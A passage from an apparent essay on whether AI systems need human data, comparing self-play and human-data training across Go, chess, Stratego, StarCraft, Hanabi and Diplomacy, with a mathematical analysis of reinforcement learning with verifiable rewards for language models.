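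So in principle the program can reach any legal game that fits within the limit of 722 moves. In practice its search is limited to 1,600 simulations, and after the first 30 moves it plays an odd move only if the search visits that move more than any other. It can also resign, which cuts off most games that look lost. Its starting point therefore excludes none of these games, but we can infer almost nothing from it about which of them training will lead to.

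The rules do fix something about the destination. Go is a two-player game of perfect information, meaning that both players see everything on the board, and it is zero-sum, because one player's win is the other's loss. For any finite game of this kind, an argument that goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1913 shows that the best achievable result depends only on the rules. Start with the finished positions, whose results the scoring rule determines. One move before the end, the player to move can pick the best of these results. Two moves before the end, the other player can choose knowing what will follow. In symbols, with V(s) as the result for the player to move,

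V(s) = maxₐ [−V(s after a)],

and applying this repeatedly reaches the empty board. For noughts and crosses the answer is a draw. In Go with a komi of 7.5 points there are no draws, so one colour must be able to force a win, although nobody has worked out which on the full board.

A perfect learner would thus discover a fact about Go that was true before it played any games. Two perfect learners, one trained on human games and the other on random ones, would have to reach the same answer, so removing the human data can change only how close a program gets to it. This is the best theoretical reason for calling self-play a form of exploration.

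AlphaGo Zero is not guaranteed to reach perfect play. A program's play would be perfect if it had exact values for its own play in every position and no change of move in any position would improve the result. AlphaGo Zero's values are approximate, and it trains only on positions from its own recent games, so it can be badly wrong about positions that rarely occur in them.

There can be more than one way to play perfectly. Several moves may preserve a win, and the reward is +1 whether the margin is half a point or fifty. The rules also don't settle which concepts a player should use. A player with a table of the best move for every position could play perfectly without any notion of territory, but *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) gives the number of possible Go positions as roughly 10¹⁷⁰, far too many to store. Every real player therefore has to compress that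 information, and there may be many good ways to do it. Human concepts such as influence are one way, and a learner that starts from nothing might find the same concepts or quite different ones.

A program can also find an excellent move without inventing a new method of learning or of finding moves. The argument about a fixed result doesn't apply to a game such as Diplomacy, where several players form coalitions and a good plan depends on what the others expect.

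### Reward on top of human text

A language model before any reinforcement learning is called a base model. It is an imitator, and training pulls it towards the distribution of its mostly human text. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes answers to problems and a program called a verifier checks them. In a common version, the model earns the reward r but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model:

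maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the problem, y is a complete answer drawn from the policy π, π_ref is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy for a given problem, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging turns it into

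β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the base model gives an answer zero probability, its probability remains zero after training, whatever its reward.

An answer whose probability starts slightly above zero can become much more likely. If the base model gives a correct answer a probability of one in a million, the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others, and β = 0.1, then the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. After rescaling, the answer has a probability of about 2 per cent. Halving β to 0.05 would raise it to 99.8 per cent. But training learns only from answers that the model produces, and the chance that 10,000 samples contain this one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or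 about 1 per cent.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, calculates its learning signal. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer fails, each reward equals the average, so the model gets no learning signal from the verifier.

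### The argument from support

A policy's support is the set of outputs with more than zero probability. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLVR which learns from the model's own samples cannot add a correct answer to the base model's support, because an answer with zero probability is never sampled and so never rewarded. *On the Limits of RLVR* claims only that such training "predominantly preserves" the support.

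As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, real language models never assign a probability of exactly zero. The last step of the network, a function called softmax, gives every possible token (a word or piece of a word) a positive probability, so every text is in the support from the start. The theorem is true, but it excludes nothing that a real model could write. The same goes for their corollary that RLVR cannot beat the base model given unlimited attempts, because both models would then solve any problem with a correct answer of finite length.

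Wu and colleagues therefore move to what they call empirical support, the correct answers whose probability exceeds a small threshold such as one in ten thousand. They derive an upper limit on how much probability a training step can give to an answer below the threshold. The limit grows with the multiplier for a correct answer and with how far the model has already moved from the base. Since no probability can exceed 1, the limit is useful only when it is below 1. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is so large that this requires a divergence from the base of less than about a billionth. The limit therefore helps only when the penalty is strong and training barely changes the model.

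They also state that RLVR always lowers the entropy of the answers, making the model's output less varied, but this cannot be right as a general theorem. In the example above, a model that nearly always gave one wrong answer would now give a correct one 2 per cent of the time, so its output would be more varied. One would expect entropy to fall when the base model already spreads its attempts over many answers and a few of them are correct.

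The account of training without a penalty is more persuasive. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the ideal policy keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions. If the base model wrote one kind of proof a thousand times as often as another, the trained model would too, although the verifier accepts both. The base model's tendencies, largely learned from people, would still influence which correct answers the trained model gives. This result holds only in the limit. With no penalty at all, any mixture of correct answers earns full reward, and the mixture that training reaches depends on the path it took.

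### From zero to merely unlikely

The practical obstacle is how rarely a good answer appears. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), by Foster and colleagues, studies this in terms of coverage, which is roughly how well the base model's samples already include the desired answers. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, summarise the result as showing that in many cases reinforcement learning needs good coverage to succeed. Coverage is a matter of degree, so it fits real models better than support does.

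However, a model's coverage can grow during training. The formula for π* treats each answer as a separate entry in a table, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all answers, so rewarding one answer can make others more likely. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time. The whole proof then has a probability of about one in a million. If the model practises on easier problems, and is rewarded only for answers it has already written, its success rate on each step might rise to one half. The proof's probability would then be about one in a thousand, and 10,000 samples would contain it about ten times.

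Barzilai and colleagues analyse when a reward for the final answer can teach a model to combine skills in this way. In their simplified model, the network already has a fixed set of skills and must learn which to use at each step. Whether it learns this depends on the task-advantage ratio, which is the chance of success if the model uses a given skill at a given step, divided by the chance if it doesn't. If the right skill raises success from 10 to 30 per cent, the ratio is 3 and training reinforces the skill. When the right skills have a clear enough advantage throughout, the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the number of steps.

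Without that advantage, training can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong combination. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and any mistake along the way turns the result into a coin toss. While most steps are wrong, getting one more right leaves the chance of success at about a half, so the reward barely reinforces that step. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a poor base model can create such a situation even in simple problems. Their positive result is also limited, because the model retries each problem until it succeeds but the count of rounds omits the failed attempts, and the skills themselves never change. The result explains how new combinations could arise from old skills, but not where a new skill would come from.

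Self-play eases this difficulty because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. Each side has a reasonable chance of winning, so the results keep showing which moves are better. A fixed set of hard theorems doesn't adjust to the learner's level, so a language model depends on the human text it was trained on to find its first proof, and it starts out with the habits in that text.

### What AlphaGo Zero was given

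AlphaGo Zero had no human games, but it did not start with nothing. Silver and colleagues list four kinds of domain knowledge, which someone would have to replace before the program could learn another game:

1. The rules. Besides supplying the legal moves, they let the search work out what a move does to the board and score finished games.
2. Tromp-Taylor scoring, for training games and inside the search.
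3. The shape of the board. The network receives each position as a 19 × 19 image, matched to the grid.
4. The symmetries of Go. Training includes rotated and reflected copies of each position, the search evaluates positions in a random orientation, and the network always sees the board from the side of the player to move.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, rejects the claim that AlphaGo Zero learned "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. He describes any agent's cognition as a function of its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. AlphaGo Zero had built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, whereas a true blank slate would start with only a minimal algorithm for learning.

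Marcus puts most weight on two items that are not on Silver and colleagues' list. One is the tree search, which programmers supplied, so the program did not have to learn it. The other is convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detector all over the board, so a program that learns a shape in one corner can recognise it in another. He contrasts AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick movements, and used no tree search. He suspects that DeepMind tried that program on Go and failed, but offers no evidence. He concludes that AlphaGo Zero demonstrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

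Marcus reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, took the opposing view in a debate with him in October 2017. LeCun held that an AI system needs none of the ten elements that Marcus wanted to build in, which included representations of objects and causality. But LeCun's claim was about AI in general, and it does not contradict Marcus's description of AlphaGo Zero.

A more direct reply is that the inventory contains no advice on how to play well. Tree search and convolution aren't specific to Go, since the search would work for any game with known rules and the network design came from image recognition. Silver and colleagues claimed to have used no domain knowledge "beyond game rules", which is nearly accurate if one counts the symmetries as consequences of the rules. Marcus is right about the phrase "tabula rasa" and about the paper's title, "Mastering the game of Go without human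 knowledge". His objection that the program could not learn the rules of a game is now dated, because in 2019 DeepMind presented MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of moves instead of being given the rules to use in its search.

Unlike the rules, convolution and tree search affect only which games the program is likely to find, and when. Convolution passes information between neighbouring points, so it suits local shapes better than distant connections. This may be why AlphaGo Zero was slow to understand ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and that human beginners learn early. Silver and colleagues call the delay surprising but do not explain it.

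Marcus also warns against inferring too much from the program's success. He argues that when a system works with a small set of built-in parts, its designers have shown that those parts suffice for the tasks they tried, and perhaps for similar ones. He describes the tasks for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as two-player, zero-sum games with perfect information, no element of chance and discrete moves. This is very nearly the class of games in which the rules fix a best result in advance.

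## Controlled comparisons: game players with and without human data

Two perfect learners of Go would reach the same result whether or not they started from human games. Real learners are far from perfect, so only experiments can show how much starting from human games matters. The ideal experiment would train one program twice, with the same network, search, computing power and time, and include human games in only one of the runs. Few published comparisons come close to this, and the best-known match results do not.

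### One network design, trained in two ways

The cleanest test was run alongside AlphaGo Zero's first training run, which lasted three days. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of identical design for three days to predict the moves of amateurs on KGS, an online Go server. Both networks played using a tree search. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so the player trained on human games was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

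The researchers also tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on. The human-trained network's top-ranked move matched the professional's in 54.3 per cent of positions, and AlphaGo Zero's matched in 49.0 per cent. AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player but predicted professional moves less accurately, which Silver and colleagues take as a hint that its strategy may differ in kind from human play. The gap is limited evidence of this, though, because AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game and still matched the professionals about half the time, with many legal moves to choose from.

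AlphaGo Zero was also better at forecasting who would win the professional games. Its error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.25 for calling every game even. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two networks' results, but the data tables are clear.) Training may explain part of the difference, because the researchers gave forecasts only a hundredth of the usual weight in the human-trained network to stop it memorising results.

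This test compares imitation alone with self-play alone. The human-trained network learned from amateur games without any self-play afterwards, and professional games might have made it stronger. The result shows that self-play can make a network stronger than copying amateurs can, but not that learning from human games first would make a self-play network weaker.

### Imitators that outplay their teachers

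A program that learns by imitation can filter out mistakes that its teachers don't share. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the extent of this effect with chess models. They trained three models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, limiting the players to those rated below 1,000 for the first model, 1,300 for the second and 1,500 for the third. The models received no reward and did no search. The researchers estimated the models' ratings from games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to several weaker levels.

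The outcome depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable move. With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500, higher than any player in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data. Filtering works when players make different mistakes, and the stronger players' games had less of that variety.

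A gain of 500 points is large, but a rating of 1,500 is still the level of an ordinary hobby player. The method also works only if the good move already appears in the recorded games and is more common there than any single bad move.

A 2025 follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by Natalie Abreu and colleagues, distinguishes this effect from two others. A model may learn which teacher to follow on each subject, so that it does well wherever any one of them does. It may also combine facts that no single teacher had all of. Abreu and colleagues studied these effects with simulated experts whose knowledge they could control, which makes the mechanisms clear but leaves open how much each contributes in a model trained on data from real people. All three effects can make an imitator better than any of its teachers. Only the last produces answers that no teacher could have given, and it still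 relies on facts the teachers supplied.

### Human games first, self-play afterwards

Matches between AlphaGo's versions suggest, but do not prove, that starting from human data does lasting harm. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017.

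Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The programs had five seconds per move.

| Player | Start of training | Network | Handcrafted features and rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | Separate policy and value | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Separate policy and value | Yes | 3,739 |
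| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Combined | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Random play | Combined | No | 5,185 |

The 100–0 result is weak evidence about human data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network. Silver and colleagues measured how much that mattered by training four network designs on the same self-play games. Replacing the old layers with residual ones, which make deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with a 1,200-point lead loses about one game in a thousand. The new design could therefore have produced a score close to 100–0 even if both programs had learned from the same games, although ratings from matches between closely related programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

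Master is a fairer opponent because it had AlphaGo Zero's network design, search and method of reinforcement learning. But besides its human start, Master had two things that AlphaGo Zero lacked. Its network received handcrafted features, which are facts about the position that programmers had chosen to compute, and its search used rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end to estimate who is ahead. Silver and Hassabis write that removing these helped to improve performance, so some of the 327-point gap between the two programs may be unrelated to human games.

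To isolate the effect of human data, one would start AlphaGo Zero from the network trained on KGS games, change nothing else, and see whether its learning curve eventually meets the original's. Silver and colleagues did not report such a run. Their conclusion that pure reinforcement learning ends up "much better" than training on human expert data holds when the comparison is with imitating human games, but the Master match does not establish it.

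The ratings do show that a program can start from human games and still far surpass human level. Master started that way and won every game against the best professionals. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, which had also started from human games. That gap is more than three times the one between Master and AlphaGo Zero, so most of the progress since the match against Lee Sedol came before DeepMind removed the human data.

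### Chess, shogi and Stratego

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then tested whether the method depended on something special about Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, they applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, to shogi (Japanese chess) and again to Go, training a separate network for each. The program, AlphaZero, no longer used the symmetries of the Go board, because chess and shogi have no equivalent. It also allowed for draws.

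AlphaZero overtook the 2016 champion version of Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi champion Elmo in under two. These times are short partly because 5,000 chips were generating games. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, by 60 games to 40.

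These matches compare self-play with human design more than with learning from human games. Stockfish and Elmo judged positions with formulas that experts had written and refined over many years. AlphaZero also ran on different hardware and searched far fewer positions, 80,000 per second to Stockfish's 70 million. The matches show that learning that starts from random play works in several games, but not how much training on grandmasters' games first would have helped or hurt AlphaZero.

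Another set of games helps test whether a self-taught program plays well only in the positions it usually reaches. AlphaZero played Stockfish 100 times from each of the twelve most popular human openings, winning 290 of the 1,200 games, drawing 886 and losing 24. This was a mild test, since AlphaZero had often reached the same openings in training, but the popular human openings clearly did not expose a serious weakness.

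In Stratego, a board wargame, each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent which is which, and wins by capturing the other's flag. Because the pieces are hidden, a player doesn't know the exact position on the board, so the simple argument that works backwards from the end of a game fails. Good play also has to be partly random, since an opponent who can predict a bluff will punish it. But Stratego is a two-player, zero-sum game, and John von Neumann proved that in finite games of this kind each player has a mixture of strategies whose average result can't fall below a fixed value, whoever the opponent is. A program that finds this mixture doesn't need information about how people play.

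DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, learned by self-play without human games. It won 42 of 50 counted games on the Gravon website in 2022. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, as expecting it to do "very well" at a world championship. At the 2023 championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

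Ataraxos, the program Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), also learned without human data and did much better. In July 2025 it played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and return to it in later games. *Nature* published the work in its 1 October 2026 issue, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

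Neither Ataraxos nor DeepNash used human data, so the lack of it can't explain why Ataraxos succeeded where DeepNash had not. Ataraxos trained on about 160 million games for less than $8,000, while DeepNash trained on 5.5 billion, at a cost Sokota and colleagues put at $3 million or more. They credit a faster simulator and a better way of controlling the learning. In games with hidden information, self-play can cycle, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one. Ataraxos took large steps early in training and smaller ones later, and a penalty kept its policy from changing too abruptly. A second penalty pulled its policy towards one that picks a movable piece at random and then a random move for it. The language-model training described earlier uses the same mathematical penalty to stay close to a model of human text, but the random policy used here contains no human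 behaviour.

Experienced players found its style unusual. It put its flag in the back corner more often than people do, although players consider that spot hard to defend, and it placed strong pieces near the front. It tried some bluffs that people consider far too risky, and when it was losing, it stalled in ways that some players found rude. These are players' impressions rather than measured frequencies, but they fit the pattern in Go.

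### When random play finds nothing

Two-player StarCraft II is also strictly competitive, but much harder to learn from random moves. Players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and see only the parts of the map near their own units. A beginner who presses buttons at random will hardly ever build an army, let alone win a battle.

Researchers expected to need human games for StarCraft. *StarCraft II* (2017) recommended using recorded games to start or supplement reinforcement learning. That summer, *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017) called pre-training on human games "a critical step" in AlphaGo's success. Within months, AlphaGo Zero showed that Go did not require this step, but the researchers turned out to be right about StarCraft.

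*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked players. Its agents began by imitating recorded human games, and then a smaller set by stronger players. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), training also used a summary of the first 20 buildings and units from a human game to set the opening an agent should follow, and a penalty to discourage it from straying too far from human actions. This help mattered most at the start of a game, when there is little fighting and so little feedback.

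After learning to imitate human players, AlphaStar trained in a league, in which many agents played one another and some tried to find weaknesses in the rest. According to DeepMind (2019), the league started only with agents that had learned from human games. The agents that looked for weaknesses also returned to their human-trained state from time to time, which kept the league's strategies varied. AlphaStar therefore relied on human data throughout its training, whereas AlphaGo had used it mainly as a starting point.

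*AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that the agent trained only by imitation reached gold level, a middling rank, and that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster only when its training began with human demonstrations. DeepMind's researchers also ran ablations, which remove one component of a system at a time, and found that the agents trained without human data were far weaker than the others.

Sokota and colleagues point out that their ablation removed components from a finished design without retuning the rest. The results therefore show how much each component matters within that design, but not how well a system could do without it. The same caution applies to AlphaStar's ablation, because its designers built the system around human games. A system designed to learn without them might have found another way through the early stages.

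Such a system has since appeared for a simpler game. In Generals.io, two players expand across a partly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent from random play with a reward only for winning or losing. This failed on the full-sized map because a random player rarely finds the enemy base. They therefore started with the bases only 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages, until the bases were 17 to 28 steps apart. The agent advanced a stage once it won 60 per cent of its games against an opponent making random moves.

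After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent could beat the best human players. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public site, and beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67. It also won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, an earlier program that had started by copying expert games, and lost the other because of a failed connection. Straka and Schmid had built zero v3 themselves a year before, with a different network and a much slower simulator, so the score doesn't measure the effect of human data.

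A controlled test in the same study examined another form of human help, extra human-designed rewards for progress during the game. Zero v3 had received such rewards, and Straka and colleagues trained agents with and without them. Agents with the extra rewards led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours, but by only 90 after 48. This suggests that the advantage fades with training, though the test ended before the lead had disappeared. OpenAI's program for the battle game Dota 2 also learned without human demonstrations but used detailed, hand-designed rewards.

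Recorded human games are only one way to lead a learner to its first successes. Designers can also bring the goal closer, as when they move the bases together, or reward steps towards it. Both methods still depend on people, because someone has to know what progress looks like. But moving the bases together restricts the learner less than a record of expert play does, because it doesn't favour any particular way of winning.

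### Partners with expectations of their own

Human data has a different role when players must cooperate. In the card game Hanabi, a team builds five stacks of coloured cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few hints about colours or numbers. Good teams give hints extra meaning, so "this card is red" might also mean "play your newest card". Such a code is a convention in Lewis's sense, like driving on the left.

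Programs that learn Hanabi by self-play invent codes of this kind and become excellent partners for copies of themselves. Sokota and colleagues built a version of Ataraxos for Hanabi that averaged 24.65 points with two players and reached the perfect score in 77.5 per cent of games, always playing with a copy of itself. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues (2020) paired agents that had trained separately with the same algorithm. The agents scored about 24 with themselves, but their average fell to about 2.5 with one another.

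Hu and colleagues explain the failure with a simple game. Two strangers must each choose one of ten levers, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the last pays 0.9. Self-play will settle on one of the nine, since it pays more, but another pair may well settle on a different one. If J(π, π′) is the expected reward when policy π plays with π′, self-play looks for the policy with the highest J(π, π). Other-play, their remedy, instead maximises

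E_φ[J(π, φ(π))],

where φ randomly relabels things that are interchangeable under the rules. The nine equal levers are interchangeable, so a player who picks one of them will match a relabelled partner only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The odd lever keeps its label and earns 0.9. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, and other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from about 2.5 to about 15.

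Off-belief learning, which Hu and other colleagues introduced in 2021, removes more of the hidden code. The agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy had chosen them, but assumes that future actions will follow the policy it is learning. If the fixed policy is random, a hint of "red" carries only its literal meaning, because a random player intends nothing by it. These agents scored about 21 both with themselves and with separately trained copies. The researchers could then repeat the process, using each round's policy to interpret actions in the next, to add conventions in a controlled order that every copy would share.

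Neither remedy uses human data. Both keep the learner from adopting arbitrary codes, which helps it play with a stranger who reasons in the same way. But neither lets it learn which arbitrary codes a group of people already uses.

Diplomacy combines this problem with competition. Seven players each command a European power, write their orders in secret and reveal them together. An attack usually needs a neighbour's support, so plans depend on other players' cooperation. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play the version without negotiation. Exploration was difficult because a turn can offer more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders. DORA learned to propose promising combinations, and its training added new ones when they improved on the current proposals.

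In a two-player variant of Diplomacy, DORA became superhuman without any human data. In the full seven-player game, the same approach produced an agent whose strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

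DORA comes closer than any Go program to an independent way of playing, because the rules don't determine whether its equilibrium or the human one is correct. But that independence was a handicap at a table of players with human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues suggested that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman Diplomacy, and the next agent from the group, Diplodocus, brought human data back in. In simplified form, it looks for the policy π that maximises

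E[u] − λ KL(π ‖ h),

where u is the agent's score, h is a policy learned from human games and λ sets the cost of departing from it. A large λ gives nearly human play, while a small one lets the agent pursue its score more freely. Training with this penalty also yields a model of how people are likely to respond, which the agent can use in planning.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other player with more than two games. They took first and third place in a separate Elo ranking. Cicero, a related program by Meta, plays Diplomacy with negotiation and also learned from human games and messages. Clubic reports that Cicero reached the top 10 per cent of an online league, and that its creator still described it as playing at human level.

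## The record of play: conventions kept, dropped and replaced

Unlike a Diplomacy program, AlphaGo Zero needed to follow human conventions only if they helped it win. Its training games show which ones it kept.

### Three days of self-play

AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random. Silver and colleagues published sample games from three later points in its first run. At 3 hours, the program focused greedily on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. By 19 hours, its play showed the basics of influence, territory, and life and death (whether a group can make two eyes and so avoid capture). At 70 hours, it played a balanced game that White won by half a point. That game included several battles and a complicated ko, in which the two sides take turns capturing a stone in the same place.

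The greedy stage makes sense given the reward. Every stone left on the board scored a point in training, and a player gained from territory only if it could hold it, so capturing stones was an obvious way to beat an opponent that could not yet defend itself.

One game per stage is a small sample, but the evidence on joseki, the standard corner sequences, comes from the whole run. Silver and colleagues searched the self-play games for these sequences, counting rotated and reflected versions as the same, and noted when each of five professional joseki first appeared. Random play would almost never produce them, but a first appearance does not mean that the program had adopted the sequence. In the published charts, even the most common of the five stays well under 1 per cent.

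The researchers also recorded which corner sequence the program played most often in each round of training. These included a stone on the 1-1 point, the extreme corner of the board, where it surrounds almost nothing. At 10 hours, the program still played a weak corner move most often. By 47 hours, its most frequent sequence was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone on the 3-3 point, underneath an opponent's stone on the 4-4 point, and takes the corner territory, while the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Professionals often played this joseki too, but AlphaGo Zero later found a variation that they had not known and played it more often.

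AlphaGo Zero learned some things in a different order from people. In a ladder, the attacker leaves the fleeing stones with only one adjacent empty point after every move, and the chase zigzags diagonally until it reaches the edge of the board. One friendly stone in its path, perhaps fifteen lines away, can save the fleeing stones. A teacher can explain this in a minute to a beginner, who can then follow the diagonal by eye. AlphaGo Zero had no teacher, and it learned ladders only much later in training, after it had picked up subtler ideas. The order in which people learn Go therefore depends partly on how they teach it and how they see the board, not just on the rules.

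### What rediscovery shows about a convention

When professionals agree on a joseki, they may have learned it from one another. AlphaGo Zero could not have copied them, so its discovery of the same joseki is further evidence that the joseki is good. If joseki were conventions in Lewis's sense, like driving on the left, the program would have matched them only by luck.

Singh, Okun and Jackson (2017) discussed AlphaGo Zero in *Learning to play Go from scratch*, a commentary published alongside the AlphaGo Zero paper. They observed that the program's opening choices and endgame methods had converged on human ones, which suggested that "we haven't been on entirely the wrong track" (quoted in American Go E-Journal, 2017). They found some of its judgements in the middle of the game "truly mysterious". This difference is plausible because people have had centuries to compare openings, which recur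 from game to game, and can often calculate an endgame exactly, whereas the middle of a game is nearly always new.

Two other findings support the idea of convergence. AlphaGo Zero's first network chose the professional's move in 49.0 per cent of positions, and the larger one that trained for 40 days did so in 51.3 per cent, so the stronger version played slightly more like professionals. Human play had also been moving towards the program's, and much of that shift happened before any such program existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of human games from the past 300 years, in which the players' moves increasingly matched those of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero.

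A rediscovered human sequence is stronger evidence that the sequence is good if the program still plays it at the end of training, since AlphaGo Zero also often played the 1-1 point for a while before dropping it. A dropped joseki is weaker evidence that the joseki is bad, because the program may have found a move that is only slightly better, or one that is just as likely to win. The published timeline also follows a single run, and another run might have settled on different sequences.

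Silver later made a broader claim in an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). He said that self-play had discovered all the joseki people played, then discarded some for joseki of its own, which top professionals now study and use. Silver's paper documents only five rediscoveries, so "all" goes beyond the published evidence. But the pattern he describes, finding a human sequence and then improving on it, matches what happened with the 3-3 invasion.

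### Move 37

AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, made the most famous break with convention in Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it played a shoulder hit at move 37, placing a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Silver explains in the same interview that players learn from a young age to do this only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo did it on the fifth. Players thought this gave the opponent more territory along the side than the influence in the centre was worth, and some assumed that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

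In its account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo calculated this figure, so it is a model's estimate, not a count of what professionals do in such positions. A low probability alone also does not make a move remarkable. Suppose that 200 of the 250 legal moves in a position each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Their combined probability is 2 per cent, so a human would play one of these unlikely moves about once every 50 turns, and it would usually be a mistake. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both rare and good. Google gave the same estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match. A person could therefore also find a good move to which the model gave a very low probability.

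AlphaGo could play a move that its human-trained network rated so low because the network's probability for a move, P, gave that move only a bonus in the search. As in AlphaGo Zero, this bonus shrank as the search visited the move. If every move has the same average result, visits end up roughly in proportion to P, so a move with a P of 1 in 10,000 gets its first visit after about 10,000 simulations.

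Suppose the other moves average 0.00, an even game, and the first visit to the rare move returns 0.10. With the constant k set to 1, the rare move now scores about 0.105 and the others about 0.01, so the search keeps returning to it. After 100 visits its bonus has almost vanished, but if its average is still near 0.10, it stays ahead and eventually becomes the most visited move. The human-trained network can therefore delay the discovery of a good move, but the search will still find it with enough simulations.

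Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) that the high value came from self-play. AlphaGo evaluated positions partly with fast simulated games, but the policy that played those games had also learned from human moves, so the value network is the likelier source. Silver and colleagues report that the version that played Lee had trained its value network on the results of AlphaGo's own fast games, and that they had repeated this process several times. Bailey inferred the role of self-play from the program's design rather than from its records of the game, but the argument fits what DeepMind has published. Bailey also notes that the move was not inevitable, because another training run might never have explored positions of that kind.

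AlphaGo also had a different reasonable option. KataGo, a later and stronger program, would have made another exchange of moves before playing the same shoulder hit, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019).

Fan Hui, the European champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, gave a different explanation. Google Arts & Culture quotes him as saying that AlphaGo's decisions were "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". That describes AlphaGo Zero, but the program that played move 37 had learned to predict expert moves before it played against itself. A program trained on human data could therefore break with convention, provided it had a reward for winning and a search that could use that reward.

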